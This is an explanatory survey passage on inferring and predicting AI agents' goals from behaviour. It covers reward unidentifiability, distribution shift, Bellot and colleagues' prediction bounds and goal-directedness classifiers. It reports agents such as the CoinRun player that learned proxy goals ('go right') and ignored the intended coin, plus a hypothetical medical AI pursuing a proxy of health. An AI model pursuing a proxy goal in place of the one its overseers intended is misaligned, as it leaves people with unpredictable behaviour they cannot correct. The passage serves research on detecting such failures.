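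The inferred utility depends heavily on the choice of β. Suppose a teacher picks the option that is better on some feature 60% of the time. With a Boltzmann planner, β times the difference in utility must equal ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.2, the difference is about 2, so the teacher cares a lot about the feature but rarely notices it. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.2, so the teacher notices the feature but hardly cares about it. Both explanations fit the choices equally well. The robot's designers choose between these explanations by assuming that people pay attention to what they have just been asked about.

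## Predicting the agent in new situations

An observer who knows the planner can still fail to predict the agent once its situation changes. Suppose the cheese has always been on the right. "It wants cheese" and "it wants to be on the right" then give the same value to every outcome that can occur. Every policy has the same expected utility under both, so any planner that depends only on those values leads to the same predictions. The two hypotheses therefore score equally well, however many trials of this kind the observer runs. But if someone puts the cheese on the left, they predict opposite moves. This is an example of distribution shift, a change between the situations in which researchers observed an agent and those in which they want to predict it.

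### Reaching the coin or going right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, final version 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for a different goal.

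Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a policy that only moved or jumped to the right, which often ran into the coin on its way. With so many levels, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall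 with the coin visible behind it.

They also tested a proprietary method, which explored the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent trained on the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. When a person chose between the candidates, the figure rose to 71.70%. That choice takes only one bit of information, because the training data had left two hypotheses tied. Outsiders can't easily check the method because it is proprietary.

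"Go right" was only one of several explanations. The agent's goal might instead have been to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. They also report that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that treated it as invisible would have, so the agents may have learned more than "go right".

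In the same paper, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. This habit was harder to remove than the one in CoinRun. Placing the cheese at random within a larger region of the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A person might have predicted either choice, since the training data gave no evidence of which one the agent would make.

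Measuring whether the agent has a goal doesn't reveal this kind of error. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to four kinds of behaviour in a grid world, treating every open square as a possible goal. The table gives the log losses in bits.

| Behaviour | Agents | Devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 8.2 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
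| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 20.3 | 43.3 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route and gets stuck elsewhere | 103.9 | 99.5 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 15.1 | 44.0 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the system that has lost its skills, but it gives the other three the same probability, including the one that goes to the wrong place. The observer can infer which square that system is aiming for, but only after watching it in the new situation.

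### What a known planner leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that even a perfectly optimising agent is consistent with many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. A reward function is consistent with the agent's behaviour exactly when, in every situation, the agent's action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. For a fixed policy, each of these totals is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do any mixture of the two and any positive multiple of either. Once the observer knows the agent's policy, watching it for longer in the same environment adds no new inequalities.

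Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, comes from changes such as rescaling that never affect what the agent would choose. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions both fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different choices in other situations. The coin and the right-hand end are one example. Another is a mouse that always takes cheese when it is available, since its choices don't show whether it would prefer bread to an empty bowl.

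An observer can remove experimental ambiguity by watching the agent in several environments. Suppose cheese is worth 1 to the mouse, an empty bowl is worth 0, and bread is worth something in between. An experimenter offers the mouse bread or a 50% chance of cheese. If the mouse takes the bread, the bread is worth at least 0.5, and the experimenter can next offer bread or a 75% chance of cheese. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so ten choices narrow it to less than 0.001. One environment can contain many such choices, so an observer can test many outcomes at once. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any environments can find a reward function over *d* states to within an error of ε using about log(*d*/ε) environments, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of states therefore adds only a fixed number of environments.

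There is also a method for choosing a nearly optimal set of environments one at a time. In a simple maze, it did much better than inference from a single environment. The guarantee that the set is nearly optimal assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that most earlier work aimed to reproduce good behaviour in a single fixed environment, without trying to generalise to new tasks. Experimental ambiguity does no harm for that purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to tell whether an ambiguity matters for a given use of the inferred reward. It characterises each source of data by its invariances, which are the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same, and characterises each use in the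 same way. An ambiguity matters only if some change to the reward function leaves the data the same but alters the result of the use.

Some ambiguities in the inferred reward are harmless when predicting what a perfect optimiser will do after its environment starts to respond differently to its actions, but others can make the predictions wrong. Rescaling the reward is harmless, and so is adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for each move from *s* to *s*′, provided that the agent's discount rate γ stays the same.

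Moving reward between the possible results of one action is more dangerous. Suppose a lever gives the mouse cheese half the time and nothing otherwise, and the mouse prefers pressing it to a crumb worth 0.4. One reward function assigns 1 to cheese from the lever and 0 to nothing, and another does the reverse. Both make the lever worth 0.5, so they predict the same behaviour. If someone repairs the lever so that it always gives cheese, the first predicts that the mouse will keep pressing it and the second predicts that the mouse will take the crumb. The same problem affects outcomes the mouse could never reach before, because their rewards had no influence on its behaviour.

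### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal exactly may fail to predict its choice, because the choice also depends on what the agent believes its actions would cause. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much the observer can still infer. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, in which a rule computes each variable from other variables and hidden random factors. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility under this model. The observer can see the utility, *Y*, which lies between 0 and 1.

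The agent's model may differ from the real world. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each option there. An agent with plenty of practice is plausibly grounded. But two models that give the same probabilities for all of these outcomes can still give different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened.

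The observer therefore considers every model that fits the data. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one option is worse than some alternative according to all those models, so that the observer can rule it out. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one option. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two options.

Theorem 1 covers a shift in which someone fixes the variables *Z* at the values *z*, while the agent sees the context *c*. Write P_d for the probabilities the observer recorded when the agent took option *d*, and E_d for the corresponding averages. For option *d*, let *m* be P_d(*c*, *z*), the share of recorded cases in which *c* and *z* occurred together, and let *r* be 1 − P_d(*z*), the share in which *Z* had some other value. The lowest expected utility that any grounded model allows for *d* after the shift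 is

low(*d*) = *m* · E_d[*Y* | *c*, *z*] / (*m* + *r*),

and the highest is

high(*d*) = (*m* · E_d[*Y* | *c*, *z*] + *r*) / (*m* + *r*).

The observer can rule out an option *d*\* exactly when low(*d*) > high(*d*\*) for some other option *d*. The data don't show what forcing *Z* to *z* would do in cases where *Z* would naturally have had another value, so the lower limits are calculated by assuming the worst about those cases and the upper limits by assuming the best.

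Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The variable *Z* describes the patient's blood pressure and is 1 for 40% of patients. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients on a second drug that fixes *Z* at 1. The problem is to predict which treatment the system will choose for them.

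There is no context here, so the denominators are 1. Treatment 1 is certain to work for the 40% whose *Z* would have been 1 anyway, and might work for all or none of the other 60%, so its expected utility is between 0.4 and 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

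Bellot and colleagues support this with two explicit models that fit all the data. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The system would make opposite choices under the two models, so the observer cannot predict its choice despite knowing its goal, its planner and the result of every treatment it has given.

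The limits would be more useful if *Z* were naturally 1 for more patients. With the same success rates, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 is 1.5 times the share of such patients, minus 1, so the observer can be sure that the system will choose treatment 1 once that share passes two thirds. If the shift will fix several variables, the observer can also get tighter limits by using data from environments where experimenters fixed some of those variables and the agent is already grounded.

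Vaguer shifts make prediction harder. If the agent learns that the causes of some variable have changed, but not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any option. Some data from the new environment can restore part of the information. Suppose the medical system moves to an older population in which *Z* is 1 for 90% of patients, and both the system and the observer know this figure. For a patient with *Z* = 1, the advantage is then guaranteed to be at least −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0. These bounds are looser than before, and the second is uninformative because an advantage can never be below −1. The formula for this case isn't always tight, so the system might be more predictable than these bounds imply.

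Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time. An agent that notices only utility differences larger than λ is predictable only if the guaranteed advantage exceeds λ. For an agent with slightly wrong probabilities, whose distributions can each differ from the true one by 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), they used sampling to estimate advantages of −0.55 and −0.88. The exact figures appear to be −0.6 and −0.9, so the sampling probably missed the worst cases. Each advantage depends on two probabilities. Both can fall by 0.1 for treatment 1, but only one can fall for treatment 0 because the other is already zero.

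The relaxation closest to CoinRun lets the agent pursue a proxy for the utility the observer sees. For example, the medical system might use its own measure of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90% of the cases where the official one is good. The guaranteed advantages are then −0.64 and −0.82. Even with full agreement in those cases, the first is −0.6 instead of −0.4, because the proxy might also count some officially bad results as good. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the official measure, both guaranteed advantages drop to −1. The limits become strictly tighter if the observer knows that no hidden factor affects both *Z* and the outcome after accounting for some recorded variable.

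### How a small difference changes MEG

A distribution shift can also change an agent's MEG. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if an early difference sends the agents to different places.

Suppose a mouse first chooses between two rooms, and then faces ten trials with cheese on the left or right. Mice A and B would both always go to the cheese in the left room and choose a side at random in the right room. They differ only in their first choice: A always enters the left room and B the right. The rooms offer the same cheese, so wanting cheese gives no reason to prefer either, and the first choice adds nothing to either score. A then finds the cheese in all ten trials and has an MEG of 10 bits, while B does no better than chance and has an MEG of zero. With a thousand trials, the scores would be 1,000 bits and zero, although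 the policies would still differ in just one situation.

Both scores correctly describe what each mouse does in the room it goes to, but they mislead an observer who uses them to predict what would happen in the other room.

### Averages, worst cases and interventions

One fix is to specify a set of environments and average over them. If an experimenter puts each mouse in either room with equal probability, A and B behave identically and get the same score. That score depends on how the observer fits the noise parameter β. Fitting a separate β for each room gives scores of 10 and 0 bits, which average 5 bits. Fitting a single β for both rooms gives 1.9 bits, because it has to match a mouse that finds the cheese 75% of the time. The single β is the better test of whether one description of the mouse holds in both rooms.

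A wrong goal can still score well on average if the situations that would reveal the error are rare. Suppose a mouse always goes right, the cheese is on the right in 98% of trials, and the observer's planner gives the better move for a given goal a probability of 0.99. "It wants cheese" then scores −0.15 bits per move, far better than the −1 of a coin flip and not much worse than the −0.01 of "it wants to be on the right". If the cheese is on each side equally often, the same hypothesis scores −3.3. The score therefore depends heavily on how the environments are weighted, and the earlier behaviour gives no reason to choose one set of weights over another.

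The second fix is to report the worst score across the environments on the list. For the mouse that always goes right, "it wants cheese" has a worst score of −6.6 bits, which reveals the error however rare the trials that expose it are. But A and B both have a worst score of zero because of the coin-flipping room, so the observer learns nothing about how well they do in the other room. If the list is long enough, any agent will usually behave oddly in at least one environment on it.

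Measuring regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, avoids part of this problem because it gives little weight to environments where no agent could do well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to training. It proves that an agent trained to do approximately as well as possible on average can learn a proxy goal, whereas one that approximately minimises its largest expected regret can't. If the coin is elsewhere in only 2% of levels, an agent that always goes right loses little on average, but its regret in those levels is large. In grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly varied levels produced proxy goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy they were designed to find. An observer could also score predictions by regret, subtracting each hypothesis's score from the best possible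 score in the same environment.

The third repair is to change something deliberately and see whether the agent responds as the hypothesis predicts. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, bases its definition of an agent on this idea. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such tests might separate an agent's true goals from goals that merely correlate with them, but leave this to future work. Moving the coin and making the wall permeable are tests of this kind. Each took a situation in which two hypotheses agreed and changed the one feature on which they differed, which is much more efficient than collecting more levels at random.

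An intervention reveals the agent's goal only if the agent can tell what has changed. A mouse that can't smell the cheese may go right out of habit even though cheese is all it wants. An experimenter can give the agent time to learn the new arrangement, but for a neural network that often means more training, and more training can change the goal. The agents that saw 2% of their coins in random places learned to want coins during that training, rather than having wanted them all along. Observers also have to think of the hypotheses before they can design an intervention to separate them, and they will always miss some.

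### Looking inside the agent

When several goals explain an agent's behaviour equally well, its internal workings might show which one it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An observer who had looked at these estimates before the test could have predicted that the agent would ignore the coin.

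The same observer would have been wrong about the permeable wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed that estimate would have stopped there or come back, but the actor went straight through every time. The critic and the actor had learned different proxies for the coin, and only the actor's determined what the agent did. The maps that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model raise a similar doubt, since information inside a network doesn't necessarily control its behaviour.

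Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try a different approach, which is to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness. They define a policy's score by comparing two ways of producing policies, one of which should yield more goal-directed ones:

G(policy) = P(policy | more goal-directed method) / P(policy | less goal-directed method).

The least goal-directed method picks a policy at random. A second draws a random reward function and finds a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward except in a few places, so an agent has to plan further ahead. If the two methods being compared supply the same number of policies, and the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then the score is G = *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.9 gives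 a score of 9.

The researchers first tried this on 10,000 small environments with ten situations and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. Half the policies were optimal for some reward function and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in one place, followed by how many other situations it could reach from the ones it visited. Optimal policies stayed in place less and could reach more situations. These clues depended on the environments' structure. When the researchers generated environments with less structure, the optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, which would make the two hard to tell apart.

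Xu and Rivera then trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematical problems. They gave feedback on one token (a word or part of a word) per text, on ten tokens or on all of them, and treated feedback on fewer tokens as the counterpart of a sparse reward. A classifier that read the models' internal activity put the three versions in the right order, even on models trained with a different set of problems. But this test compares sparse with dense rewards, and their classifier for that comparison had failed in the small environments. The result shows that training with sparse feedback leaves detectable traces, but it is much weaker evidence that the models have goals, because predicting one random token of a mathematical solution doesn't obviously require more planning than predicting all of them.

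Rajcic and Søgaard raise two broader objections. The first is that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal mechanisms, so a classifier trained on some of them may not recognise others. This is a practical problem that more varied training examples might reduce. The second is that a goal may depend partly on facts outside the agent. An astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows it. This matters for CoinRun, because an internal state that was active whenever the agent approached the end of a training level was also active whenever it approached the coin. Researchers would again have to move the coin to find out which of the two the state represents.

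Xu and Rivera's classifier is meant to detect that an agent has some goal, not to identify the goal, so even a perfect version would not have predicted where the CoinRun agent would go. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end are equally sparse goals, and an agent pursuing either would be equally far-sighted.
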